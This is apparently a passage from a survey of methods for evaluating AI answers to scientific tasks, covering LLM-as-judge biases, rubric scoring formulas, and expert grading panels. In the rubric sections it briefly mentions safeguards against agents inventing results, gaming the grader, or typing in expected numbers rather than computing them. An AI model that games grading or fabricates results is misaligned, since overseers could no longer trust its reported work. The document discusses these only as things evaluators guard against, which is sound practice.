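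The first preprint used a single completion from every model and from the judge, so a different run could have changed a task's score. On the question about two catalysts, for example, ChemCrow misread its own tool output in two of five runs. The averages also depend on the mix of tasks. A set with more molecules like aspirin would have helped GPT-4 even in the chemists' grading, and dropping the THC request removed a task on which the judge had put ChemCrow four points ahead. The judge's shift from a near tie to a preference for GPT-4 therefore can't be attributed to a change in the judge alone.

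Bran and colleagues' explanation was that a model without the understanding to answer a question also lacks the understanding to grade the answers. The paracetamol task fits this poorly. The judge was shown ChemCrow's correct starting material and mentioned it by name. In the same preprint, they credit GPT-4 with accurately describing the reaction from p-hydroxyaniline, another name for 4-aminophenol. The judge seems to have had the relevant knowledge but not used it to test the answer.

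Despite these objections, a GPT-4 judge from 2023, working with these instructions, did give high grades or explicit praise to answers with basic chemical errors. In the paracetamol, two-catalyst and Takemoto tasks, it did so even with a correct answer beside the wrong one. This shows that such a judge can rank a wrong scientific answer above a right one. The study had too few tasks to show how often this happens or to measure ChemCrow's advantage reliably, and it did not test any later judge.

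## Why a language-model judge misjudges scientific answers

EvaluatorGPT gave high grades to fluent but wrong chemistry, and the ChemCrow study can't show why. The judge may have lacked the knowledge to find the errors, or misread the molecular structures. It may have favored answers that were long, polished or similar to its own writing. It may also have needed evidence that the answers did not contain. All of these causes could have been present at once, and they call for different remedies. Later experiments separate some of these causes.

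### Questions the judge cannot answer itself

A judge without a reference answer must decide for itself whether an answer is right. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a judge's success at this depends on its ability to answer the question. The study collected human verdicts on the correctness of 1,200 model responses and compared them with those of language-model judges. Some of the questions came from BFF-Bench, a finance benchmark introduced with the study. One item in the dataset requires a comparison of three ways to report a stake in another company.

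OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the work, reports that the judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. Their agreement with people rose sharply when they also received a reference answer written by a person. The first result alone would be weak evidence that the judges lacked knowledge, because answers to those questions may be harder for anyone to grade. But adding a reference changes only the information available to the judge, so the improvement points to missing knowledge.

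The reference has to be good, though. OpenTrain AI's *LLM Judges Are Measurement Systems, Not Oracles* notes in its account of the same study that a weaker judge with human-written references can beat a stronger judge with model-written ones. A model that can't answer a question will often write a wrong reference for it, and the judge will then grade correct answers against that wrong reference.

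An overall agreement figure can hide this weakness. Suppose a judge grades 95% of answers correctly on questions it can solve and 55% on the rest. On a test where it can solve 80% of the questions, its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.87, or 87%. On a harder test where it can solve only 30%, its accuracy falls to 67%. An evaluator who validates the judge on easy questions and then uses it on research problems would not see the drop.

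Agreement is also low in some expert fields, though it is harder to show that the judges' ignorance is the reason. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) compared language-model judges' preferences between pairs of answers with those of registered dietitians on diet questions and clinical psychologists on mental health questions. The judges' overall preferences matched the specialists' 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. Ignoring ties, two graders who picked at random would agree half the time, so the judges got only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. But there is no answer key for which of two pieces of dietary advice is preferable, and two dietitians may also disagree.

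A Polish study from a year later has a similar limitation. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for the national body that hears public procurement appeals. The models scored 70 to 74 points on the knowledge test, where the examining committee expected more than 90%. Another language model's grades differed substantially from the human examiners' grades. One would expect this if the judge lacked the necessary legal knowledge, but the study did not compare it with a better-informed judge.

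### Length and fluency

The most direct way to test for a length bias is to pad an answer without adding content. Zheng and colleagues did this in 2023 with 23 answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then placed the reworded list before the original, so the padded answer made the same points twice. As judges, GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version about 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so about 9% of the time. The answers were to general questions, so the experiment does not show whether judges respond the same way to technical padding.

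In materials science, the size of the judge mattered again. For *MSQA*, Cheung, Shen and colleagues (2025) used language models and published papers to write 1,757 graduate-level questions. The judge received each answer with a reference answer, averaging about 150 words, and a rubric for grading it correct, mostly correct or incorrect. The benchmark counts the first two grades as right. GPT-4o's grades matched human graders' in 77.38% of cases. To save money, the team also tried the smaller GPT-4o-mini as judge. The table shows the percentage of answers each judge passed.

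| Model under test | GPT-4o, question only | GPT-4o, with retrieved text | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 46.4 | 51.3 | 92.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51.3 | 87.5 | 95.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled-Llama3 | 60.5 | 85.7 | 96.1 |

The models answered from the question alone in the first column, and were also given relevant passages from papers in the second. Cheung and colleagues don't specify which set of answers GPT-4o-mini, the smaller judge, graded. If it was the first, the smaller judge raised every score by at least 35 points. If it was the second, the gap is only about 8 points for Qwen but 41 for Phi-4-mini. Either way, the smaller judge gave the three models almost equal scores.

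Cheung and colleagues attribute much of this to a preference for long answers, which they saw most clearly in the DeepSeek model's results. Vague answers also passed. When one question asked how a particular hydrogen bond affects the shape and stability of the molecule methyl 3-mercaptopropionate, GPT-4o-mini accepted a general explanation of hydrogen bonding. It also accepted an answer that called the solid electrolyte Li4SnS4 an anode material, a mistake that GPT-4o caught.

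Changing the judge in those examples changes its knowledge as well as its susceptibility to long text, so the effects of length and ignorance are hard to separate in scientific work. A judge that can't recognise the function of Li4SnS4 can assess little except how the answer reads, and judges may rely on length and style more often when they don't understand the subject.

### Text that resembles the judge's own

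A judge's preference for its own text is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve the high grades it gives them. The judge is biased only if it grades them more generously than their quality warrants, and checking this requires an outside measure of quality, such as human verdicts. OpenTrain AI describes earlier research that found language-model judges can recognise their own output and favour it, and a later study that linked GPT-4's preference to familiarity, which researchers measure as low perplexity.

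Perplexity is a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

where p₁ is the probability that the model assigned to the first token, p₂ the probability of the second token given the first, and so on. If every token had a probability of one half, perplexity would be 2. At one tenth it would be 10.

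If a judge favours text because it recognises its own work, an evaluator can use a judge from another company. That may not help much if the judge favours predictable text, since the same prose is probably predictable to models with similar training data. A preference for predictable text could also put tool-grounded answers at a disadvantage, whoever wrote them, because registry numbers, measured values and SMILES strings often come from the tools and are harder to predict than an explanation in textbook English.

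References reduce both this bias and the knowledge problem, at least according to OwnYourAI's account of the results from Krumdick and colleagues. But a reference written by a model can reintroduce the bias. For their materials questions, Cheung and colleagues had three models draft reference answers, then used GPT-4o both to merge the drafts and to judge answers against the result. GPT-4o did not grade its own answers in the main comparison, but an answer phrased the way it would phrase it was more likely to match the reference.

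*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in German law, tests whether a language-model judge could stand in for a human grader. The test calculates the share of human graders that the judge equals or beats, with an allowance in the judge's favour. The judge passed with a score of 0.60 on solutions written by people, but failed with a score of 0 on solutions written by language models. For 15 model-written solutions, its pass or fail verdicts had a kappa of 0.40 with those of the human graders, and its marks were off by 13 points on average.

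A preference for machine prose could explain that pattern. Another possible explanation is that bad human answers often look bad, while a language model's wrong answers tend to be as well organised as its right ones. Fifteen solutions are too few to decide between these explanations. Other judges differed in strictness but ranked the study's 12 systems in much the same order. Their agreement does little to show that the ranking is correct if they share the same bias.

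### Chemical notation

The appearance of a SMILES string can mislead a reader about which molecule it describes. Cc1cccc(c1)C(=O)N(CC)CC looks different from the string for DEET in the first section, CCN(CC)C(=O)c1cccc(C)c1, but it is the same molecule written from the other end. The earlier string with one c moved looks almost the same as DEET's but describes a different compound. A judge that compares strings by their appearance could therefore reject the right molecule and accept a wrong one.

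A clean test would give a judge the same answers in SMILES and in words and compare its error rates. The available evidence is less direct. In *ChemOrch*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a system that writes chemistry questions and answers them with software. They used 120 database entries to set tasks such as converting a SMILES string into a chemical name or predicting a molecular property. GPT-4o without tools got 22.5% right, and the system with tools got 75%. GPT-4o was answering questions rather than judging answers, but a judge with the same difficulty could hardly check a name by reading the string.

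Huang and colleagues also tested language-model judges against people. On property prediction, judge and human agreed on 399 of 400 answers. The judge had the correct answer and only needed to check whether the model's answer matched, so this result is almost no evidence that it can read molecules. On tasks that required code for chemistry software, the judge compared the code with a correct version, and agreement was 97%. On open-ended chemistry questions, the judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.80 with human scores. Correlation is an easier standard than agreement, because a judge that scored every answer one mark too high would still have a perfect correlation of 1.

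Models can read at least some formal notation well when they have something to compare it with. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, one judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had to decide whether two equations, written as Python functions, had the same mathematical form. Different coefficients didn't matter, but a different exponent or an extra term did. GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority of five experts on 89% of 135 pairs, and its kappa of 0.77 was close to the experts' average of 0.76 with one another. Equations in Python are much more common in ordinary text than SMILES strings of unusual molecules, so this result may not carry over to chemistry.

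### Evidence that the answer does not contain

Even a knowledgeable judge can't grade some answers just by reading them. In one question, Cheung and colleagues ask how clusters of a fluorescent compound change as the liquid around them shrinks. The reference answer describes one change that settles at a size of 2 micrometres and a second below 0.5 micrometres. A chemist who had not read the paper could tell whether those sizes were plausible, but not whether they were correct.

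The work on scientific laws shows that a good fit to the data can be misleading. Agents had to find formulas that fit real data, and a separate check tested whether each formula made scientific sense, for example by staying positive where a quantity can't be negative. Across 9,279 pairs of formulas, the better-fitting one was also the more valid in only 53.6%, counting ties as half, which is barely better than chance. Even when one formula fitted far better than the other, the figure rose only to 66.4%. In a nuclear physics task, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist. Someone who saw only the formula and its excellent fit would probably have approved it.

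Supplying the evidence can make up for a lack of expertise in human graders too. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, two of its authors graded GPT-4o's answers with the official answer and the relevant legal documents in front of them. The paper describes specialised legal training as unnecessary under those conditions, and the two graders agreed with a kappa of 0.88.

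The language-model judge agreed with the human verdicts on 88.3% of the answers. Unlike EvaluatorGPT, it was more often too strict than too lenient. It passed 3.2% of the answers that people had rejected (0.9% of all answers) and failed 15% of those they had accepted (10.8% of all answers). The judge tended to fail answers that were consistent with the facts but less specific than the official one. It marked 62.1% of GPT-4o's answers right, while people marked 72.0% right. Its kappa with the humans, calculated from these figures, is about 0.74, well below the 0.88 between the two human graders.

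### Judges that matched experts in 2026

The strongest recent result in favour of judges comes from the same study of scientific laws. Its 118 problems cover six disciplines and include gas adsorption and enzyme kinetics. GPT-5.4-mini graded validity using the data, the submitted formula and a rubric drawn from published papers. It could also run the formula to check rules such as "the output must rise with temperature".

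Five researchers with scientific training then graded a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts or the names of the models. The sample had the same number of answers from each of nine models, spread across the judge's own grades so that it included plenty of poor and borderline work. The judge agreed with the experts' majority verdict on 92% of 892 individual rubric items. The kappa of 0.82 mentioned earlier comes from these items, and the experts' average kappa with one another was 0.87. The judge's grade for how much of a hidden law a model had recovered was within one level of the experts' grade on 98.5% of the answers.

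The comparison slightly favors the judge. The judge was compared with the majority vote of five experts, while the experts were compared with one another individually. A majority vote is easier to agree with because it cancels out individual mistakes. The judge and the experts also used the same rubric, so their agreement shows that the judge applied it much as the experts did, but a mistake in the rubric would mislead both.

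Agreement was even higher in chemistry, on a different task. *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) had models turn published papers into multiple-choice questions about why a molecule behaves as it does. GPT-5.2 rated each question from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including whether the wrong options were plausible and whether the marked answer was clearly the best one. Eight chemists rated 600 of the questions. Agreement between the judge and the chemists was 0.919, compared with 0.913 among the chemists.

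These figures use Gwet's AC2, which is related to kappa but can be much higher when most grades are alike. In the earlier example of 100 research plans, each grader passed 96, and kappa was only about 0.22. For AC2, the estimated chance agreement there is 2 × 0.96 × 0.04, or about 0.08, and the score is 0.94. Chen and colleagues had good reason to choose AC2, because their ratings clustered near the top of the scale. But their 0.919 does not mean better agreement than the 0.82 for scientific laws.

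The judge had also already accepted all 600 questions, with an average rating of at least 4, so the chemists saw few bad ones. On 60 rejected questions, the judge and the chemists gave the same average rating, 3.68, though equal averages don't show that they agreed on individual questions. The judge did worst on whether a reader needs the drawing of the molecule to find the answer, with agreement of 0.861, compared with 0.946 among the chemists. OpenAI models had also written the questions, so the judge may have been biased toward them. But judges from Anthropic and Google matched the chemists at least as well as GPT-5.2 did, so the high agreement did not depend on using an OpenAI judge.

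None of this tests whether GPT-5.2 can recognise a wrong answer to a chemistry problem. Rating a question whose correct answer comes with supporting text from a paper is much easier than grading a synthesis route that nobody has tried.

### Conditions that separate good results from bad

The table lists the studies in order of raw agreement between judge and human. In one of them, *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge given the correct answer graded replies to general factual questions, and one human annotator checked a sample.

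| Study | What the judge could compare the answer with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* | A second answer | 64–68% |
| Cheung and colleagues, GPT-4o as judge | A long, model-written reference | 77% |
| *Beyond Case Law* | The official answer | 88% |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, validity | A rubric, the data and the formula's behaviour | 92% |
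| *Why Don't You Know?* | The correct answer | 98–100% |
| Huang and colleagues, property prediction | The correct answer | 99.75% |

Agreement is highest when the judge has a short correct answer to check against, because it then hardly needs to know the subject. Agreement falls when the judge must decide whether two long explanations make the same points, and it is lowest when the judge has only two answers and its own knowledge. The scientific-law study is an exception, with high agreement even though its tasks had no single correct formula. Its rubric broke the question of whether a law is valid into small yes-or-no questions, many of which the judge could settle by calculation.

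These percentages come from different fields, different judges and different mixtures of right and wrong answers, so the ranking is only suggestive. The judges also got stronger between 2024 and 2026, which could account for some of the improvement. But model strength alone explains the pattern poorly, since the 2026 German law judge still failed on model-written solutions. The experiment by Krumdick and colleagues is still the most convincing evidence for the role of references, because it kept the question and answer the same.

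High agreement on property labels or exam questions is not a reason to trust a language-model judge to grade answers to a request such as "plan the synthesis of this catalyst", which lacks most of the conditions that favour such a judge.

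## How rubrics turn a scientific standard into a score

EvaluatorGPT had to determine what counted as a correct synthesis. With a rubric, experts make most of that decision in advance by writing down what a good answer must contain and how much each part is worth. The grader only marks which parts are present. The final score therefore depends as much on which criteria the experts chose and how they combined them as on the grader's marks.

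### Writing the criteria

*PRBench* covers law and finance, but its method of writing rubrics would suit chemistry as well. The benchmark has 1,100 tasks written by 182 professionals, each with 10 to 30 criteria. To weight a criterion, the writer first picks one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a whole number within that level's range. An essential point gets 8 to 10, and an optional detail gets 1 to 3. Choosing the level first should make the weights more consistent, because two experts may agree that a point is essential without agreeing on a number.

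Each criterion must test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer and not overlap with the others. It must also contain everything the grader needs to mark it, which helps most when the grader is a language model with gaps in its knowledge. To mark "gives the correct boiling point", the judge has to know the boiling point already, so the criterion should include the accepted range, as in "gives a boiling point between 128 and 133 °C".

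A second expert edits each rubric, and then an independent expert checks the finished criteria. The independent experts accepted 93.9% of them. The rules are hard to follow. One published criterion, worth 10 points, requires an answer to state four separate steps for handling a cash shortage, so an answer that states only three gets no points for it.

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI benchmark, scores each of its research questions in physics, chemistry and biology out of 10 points. Scientists wrote the questions, aiming for problems that would take a researcher at least three to five hours. At least two other experts reviewed each question, and the team discarded any on which the writer and reviewer could not agree. The team also dropped or reworked questions on which OpenAI's models scored highly, so it expects the benchmark to be biased against those models.

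Some studies have a model write the rubric. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* used one language model to draw up 15 criteria for each research goal from published papers, and another to cut the list to 10. Machine-learning experts later rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan.

### Adding up the marks

The grader marks each criterion 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the highest total possible:

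score = Σ wᵢIᵢ / Σ (positive wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and Iᵢ is its mark. A negative criterion describes a fault, and its weight comes off the total if the fault is present. For example, one criterion in *PRBench* penalises an answer for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. The denominator includes only positive weights, so a perfect answer scores 1 and a bad enough answer scores below 0.

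If a rubric has no negative criteria, making an answer longer rarely lowers its score, and each extra paragraph may meet another criterion. The co-scientist study encountered this problem when it used rubric scores to train a model, and it limited plans to 750 words.

The wording of a fault also changes the percentage. Suppose a rubric has 10 positive points and a criterion worth −5 for citing irrelevant law. An answer that earns all 10 points but has the fault scores 5/10, or 50%. Now suppose the writer turns the criterion round and gives +5 for citing only relevant law. The same answer scores 10/15, or 67%. *PRBench* has a second formula that removes the difference:

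normalised score = (Σ wᵢIᵢ − N) / (P − N)

P is the sum of the positive weights and N is the sum of the negative weights. Here they are 10 and −5. The first version now also scores (5 + 5) / (10 + 5), or 67%. *PRBench* uses this formula to compare categories of criteria, such as accuracy and practical usefulness, but not to calculate its headline scores.

### Two rubrics for the same two syntheses

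The two answers about Takemoto's catalyst show how much the choice of criteria matters. ChemCrow gave one short step with quantities, and GPT-4 gave a longer, six-step answer that ends in the wrong molecule. The rubric below, which is an illustration and was not part of the ChemCrow study, covers only clarity and completeness.

| Criterion | Weight | ChemCrow | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States each step and its product | 3 | Met | Met |
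| Explains the purpose of each step | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Discusses stereochemistry | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Gives quantities and reaction conditions | 2 | Met | Not met |
| **Total** | **10** | **5** | **8** |

GPT-4 scores 8 points and ChemCrow scores 5. If we add a criterion worth 10 points, "the route leads to Takemoto's catalyst", ChemCrow meets it and GPT-4 does not. ChemCrow then has 15 of 20 points (75%) and GPT-4 has 8 (40%), although their answers and their marks on the original four criteria have not changed.

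The new criterion reverses the order only if it is worth more than 3 points, because ChemCrow started 3 points behind. At 2 points, GPT-4 would still win by 8 to 7. A negative criterion that doesn't mention the target could also reverse the order. Taking off 4 points for unnecessary protection steps, one of the chemists' real objections, would leave GPT-4 with 4 points to ChemCrow's 5.

A careless judge could still misapply the new criterion by accepting GPT-4's claim that its product is Takemoto's catalyst. A better criterion would require the final product to have a dimethylamino group on the ring carbon next to the one that holds the thiourea. GPT-4's route leaves an alcohol at that position.

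### Requirements that an answer cannot make up for

A chemist may feel that 40% is still too much for a synthesis of the wrong molecule. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) avoids such generous partial credit by making some criteria compulsory. Its 56 tasks come from the research of 42 physicists. A tool-using agent gets a brief like one a supervisor might give at the start of a project, and must return numerical results and a manuscript. A program compares the numbers with reference values. A second agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then grades the manuscript and the first agent's files against a rubric.

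The rubric has two kinds of criteria. "Blockers" are pass-or-fail requirements for scientific validity. The other criteria cover quality, with a mark sᵢ of 0, 1 or 2 and a weight wᵢ from 1 to 10. The final score is

100 × Σ wᵢsᵢ / (2 × Σ wᵢ)

if the numbers and every blocker pass, and 0 otherwise. The sums run over the quality criteria only. With "leads to the target" as a blocker in the Takemoto example, GPT-4 would score 0 and ChemCrow 50.

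Blockers greatly reduce the reported success rates. Claude Opus 5.5, the best system tested, got the numbers right in 45.8% of its 168 runs, but it both got them right and passed the blockers in only 27.4%. Blockers can also change how the systems rank. Google's Gemini 4 Argon got the numbers right in 31.5% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra in 28.6%, but with the blockers applied, the rates fell to 8.3% for Gemini and 14.3% for GPT. The margins of error are around 4 to 7 points, so neither ordering is certain.

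For the best systems, the score seems to depend almost entirely on whether a run passes the compulsory part, and little on the quality criteria. Opus 5.5 averaged 26.0 points over all its runs, counting failures as 0. Dividing by its pass rate gives an average of about 95 points per passing run.

*FrontierScience* has no compulsory criteria, and an answer passes with any 7 of the 10 points. In a sample problem about waves in a plasma, the general formula that the question asks for is worth 1 point, so an answer could miss it and still pass. Restricting the analysis to two harmonics is also worth 1 point, although the question says that two are enough.

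Compulsory criteria have a drawback too, because one wrong mark can make a good answer fail. Suppose a rubric has five compulsory criteria, and the judge wrongly fails each of them 3% of the time, independently. A perfect answer would pass only about 86% of the time (0.97⁵). An agent that nearly finished also gets the same score as one that did nothing useful.

### Rubrics in the shape of a tree

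Large projects need partial credit, and a flat list of hundreds of criteria is hard to weight sensibly. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, arranges its criteria as trees. Agents must reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing all the code themselves. One of each paper's authors helped write its rubric.

The top of the tree is the whole task, such as reproducing the paper's main contributions. Branches divide the task into smaller and smaller requirements. The requirements at the ends of the branches, called leaves, are each either met or not. The writers kept splitting requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check a leaf in under 15 minutes. The trees for the 20 papers have 8,316 leaves in total.

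Scoring starts at the leaves, and each branch gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it. Suppose a paper has two contributions with weights 2 and 1, and the second has four equal leaves. Each of those leaves is worth 1/3 × 1/4, or 1/12, of the total. If the rubric writer splits the same contribution into eight equal leaves, each is worth half as much, but the contribution still counts for a third. In a flat list, doubling the criteria on one topic would double its points unless somebody adjusted the weights.

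*PaperBench* has three types of leaf, which check whether the agent wrote correct code, whether the code ran, and whether it produced the paper's result. Before grading, a fresh computer runs the agent's code from the beginning, so the agent can't just type in the numbers it was supposed to find. For leaves about results, the judge sees the output files but not the source code, so code that only looks right gets no credit on those leaves.

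The mix of leaves strongly affects the score. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, scored 24.4% on the full rubrics and 43.4% on a cheaper version that grades only the leaves about writing code. Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation between o1's scores on the two versions. The figures are too old to describe current agents, but the gap between them shows why a percentage from a rubric means little without its list of criteria.

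*COMPOSITE-STEM* (2026) is a more recent example of the move from questions to projects. It pairs expert-written science tasks with computer environments where an agent can work, whereas *FrontierScience* tested models without web browsing.

### How well judges apply expert rubrics

The *PRBench* kappas mentioned earlier (about 0.60 between o4-mini and the experts, and 0.59 between experts) come from answers to 101 tasks. GPT-4.1 did as well as o4-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.54. The judges compare well with the experts partly because the experts' agreement with each other is low. Although the rubric writers had tried to make every criterion objective, two qualified professionals still often disagreed about whether an answer met it.

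Starace and colleagues tested judges on partial reproductions of five papers that people had already graded leaf by leaf. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random marking. The larger o1 reached 0.84 but cost $830 per paper instead of $66. GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.59 with the same criteria, so a detailed rubric evidently does not make up for a weak judge. Starace and colleagues say that even o3-mini, their chosen judge, is less accurate than an expert.

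Wang and colleagues report that model and human judgements "did not meaningfully differ" with their rubrics, but they give no agreement figure in their description of the method. Their judge, GPT-5, returns one number for the whole rubric, so an expert who disagrees with a total of 6 can't tell which criteria GPT-5 thought the answer had met.

The co-scientist study found much weaker agreement. Three experts and three language-model judges compared each of 100 pairs of research plans. The judges' majority vote on which plan was better overall matched the experts' in 69% of cases, with a kappa of 0.30. The best individual judge, GPT-5-Thinking, matched the experts in 75% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 matched them in only 50%, with a kappa of 0.08.

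Percentage agreement was higher on relatively objective questions, such as which plan better met the stated requirements, than on which was clearer to carry out. Kappa tells a different story:

| Judge | Requirements: agreement | Requirements: kappa | Clarity: agreement | Clarity: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 84% | 0.33 | 66% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 0.26 | 50% | 0.09 |
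| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78% | −0.09 | 64% | 0.22 |

The plans came from two versions of a model, and the experts preferred the same version on requirements 77% of the time. They were more evenly split on clarity, so chance agreement was less likely there. After correction for chance, only Gemini was clearly better on the objective question, and Claude was worse.

The same judges were much stricter than the experts on individual criteria. When experts marked a criterion as not met, the judges agreed 89–98% of the time. When experts marked it as met, the judges agreed only 22–49% of the time. The experts tended to accept a criterion if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. Under the study's grading method, judges are instructed to fail a criterion if the relevant part of the plan breaks any of seven general guidelines, including one on wasted cost and effort. Much of the gap may therefore come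 from experts and judges having different ideas of what "met" means.

A judge's strictness matters a great deal for a claim such as "this agent passes 15% of physics tasks", but less for ranking systems if the judge is equally strict with all of them. You and colleagues had the task authors examine 168 runs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and other physicists then checked their reports. Twenty-five runs had passed, and nine had failed although the work was correct. Those nine were only 5% of all runs, but 26% of the 34 that deserved to pass. Correcting the mistakes raised the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. The fault was sometimes in the task rather than the judge, and You and colleagues repaired the tasks and repeated the affected runs or grades. The audit concentrated on explaining failures, so it is a weaker check on bad work that passed.

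A rubric also does not remove a judge's preference for models from its own family. When You and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade runs from their first round, it agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on almost all of Astra's runs but was more lenient on runs by other Claude models.

### What rubrics miss, and the remedies

A rubric can't measure a quality that nobody thought to write down. For example, a reasonable rubric for ChemCrow's answer about the cost of making atorvastatin might require a price for each ingredient, a correct sum, a comparison with the finished drug and a clear conclusion. The answer meets all four criteria but is wrong because it compares prices for different amounts.

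One remedy is to watch agents fail before finishing the rubric. You and colleagues require at least three trial runs for every task, and a second physicist reads the records to look for good work that failed and bad work that passed. They also apply some criteria to every task, including checks for invented results and for attempts to game the grading. The co-scientist study has a general guideline against overlooked flaws for the same reason. Such catch-all items apply to more kinds of problems, but graders find them harder to apply consistently. The study's judges agreed poorly on overlooked flaws, but reached kappas of about 0.57 to 0.63 on whether a plan covered everything in a criterion.

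Another problem arises when the rubric's writer has only one solution in mind. A sample question from *FrontierScience* asks how chemists can modify certain nitrogen atoms in a ring-shaped nickel compound, and how this changes the compound's properties. The rubric gives a point for describing one process that uses thiolates (sulphur compounds), which the question never mentions. Several other points depend on the products of that process. An answer that describes another workable method could therefore fail even if its chemistry is good.

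You et al. checked their rubrics by grading the task authors' own papers and manuscripts, which were available for 33 tasks and scored 96.2% on average. This is good evidence that the criteria are not impossibly strict, but not that they would score other valid approaches fairly, because the task authors wrote the rubrics from the same research. One common reason agents failed in the audit was that they missed the literature the task's author had identified as key, and another physicist might have chosen different papers. A stronger test would be to grade a good solution written by someone who had never seen the task author's solution.

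Writers can reduce the problem by describing what the answer must achieve instead of the method. Any route to Takemoto's catalyst can meet the criterion about the dimethylamino group, while only routes like ChemCrow's would meet "couples an amine with an isothiocyanate". The instructions in the co-scientist study say that if a criterion gives examples after "such as", an answer may use other valid ones. Reviewers for *FrontierPhysics* look for numerical tolerances so tight that a correct physical model would fail. The problem hardly arises on *PaperBench*, where the task is to reproduce one particular paper.

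Vague criteria cause a different problem. "Shows a sound understanding of the synthesis" is a single yes-or-no item, but the grader has to form an overall impression to mark it, as EvaluatorGPT did when it praised GPT-4's "deep understanding". A score based on ten such items would look precise but would still be a total of ten impressions.

Splitting the item into smaller ones helps, as *PaperBench* does with its leaves. If an item can't be split, the writer can describe what each mark requires. In *FrontierScience*, for example, an answer gets half a point for mentioning the limits of older methods and a full point for explaining why those methods give little control over the positions in question. Some standards still don't divide well. A manuscript can cite the right papers, state its assumptions and report its errors without making a convincing case. *FrontierPhysics* grades a manuscript's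 softer qualities on its 0-to-2 scale rather than as blockers, so a disagreement about them can lower a paper's score but not fail it.

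## What expert graders add, cost and miss

Even with a good rubric, somebody has to decide whether an answer meets it. An expert can redo an analysis, or see that a correct result doesn't matter. But experts are slow and expensive, and they often disagree with each other.

### Running a panel

Evaluators need experts from the right subfield, not just the right subject. An organic chemist who can spot the missing nitrogen in a route to Takemoto's catalyst may know little about battery electrolytes. Credentials are only a rough guide to such specialised knowledge, so some evaluators also test candidates. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level tasks, gave candidates an exam in their field, then a trial round of the actual work, and excluded those who did poorly. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) required at least four years of experience in the occupation, a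 video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. *GDPval* tests models on professional work such as legal documents and spreadsheets, not on science, but it documents its expert grading in unusual detail.

Blinding, which means hiding from graders which system or person produced each answer, can change the result. In *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025), evaluators rated chemistry outputs from a model and from human experts. In the open evaluation, the model seemed slightly better than the experts on some qualities. The scores were closer in a separate blind comparison. The two evaluations may have differed in other ways, so this suggests but doesn't establish that blinding narrowed the gap.

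Removing names does not fully hide which model wrote an answer. Patwardhan and colleagues took the models' names out of the filenames but did not change the text. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. *K-Bench* (2026), which uses language models to grade agents' work on real scientific requests, also redacts company names inside the text and withholds the cost per token, since the price can identify the seller, but the writing style remains visible. An evaluator could have every answer rewritten in the same style, but the rewriting might add or remove errors.

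Each grader should also see the answers in a different random order. Otherwise one system may always benefit from coming first, or suffer because the graders are tired when they reach it.

The graders then need common instructions and need to work separately. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that research and write long reports, ten annotators with PhD-level training checked reports against rubrics. They could mark a criterion "Satisfied" only if the report stated or clearly paraphrased the required knowledge, with its essential qualifications. Two annotators graded each of 3,695 report-criterion pairs, and a third settled disagreements by going back to the relevant passages. The first two had a kappa of 0.841 before the third stepped in. This is the right stage to measure agreement, because the settled labels contain no disagreement and don't show how hard the grading was.

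### Checking an agent's statements one by one

Kosmos, an agent from Edison Scientific, spends up to 12 hours analysing a dataset and reading papers, then writes reports in which every statement cites either code or a publication. To test these reports, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) extracted 102 statements from three of them and asked scientists to mark each as supported or refuted. The scientists could not see the cited code or papers, so they had to run their own analysis or search the literature themselves. This made them less likely to repeat an assumption hidden in the agent's code.

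The study gives percentages, and the counts below follow from them.

| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

A judge with only the report would have had little chance of finding the eight wrong data statements. Mitchener and colleagues think the synthesis statements failed for a different reason, which is that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Spotting that mistake takes knowledge of the field. The sample had only 19 synthesis statements, so the true share of accurate ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

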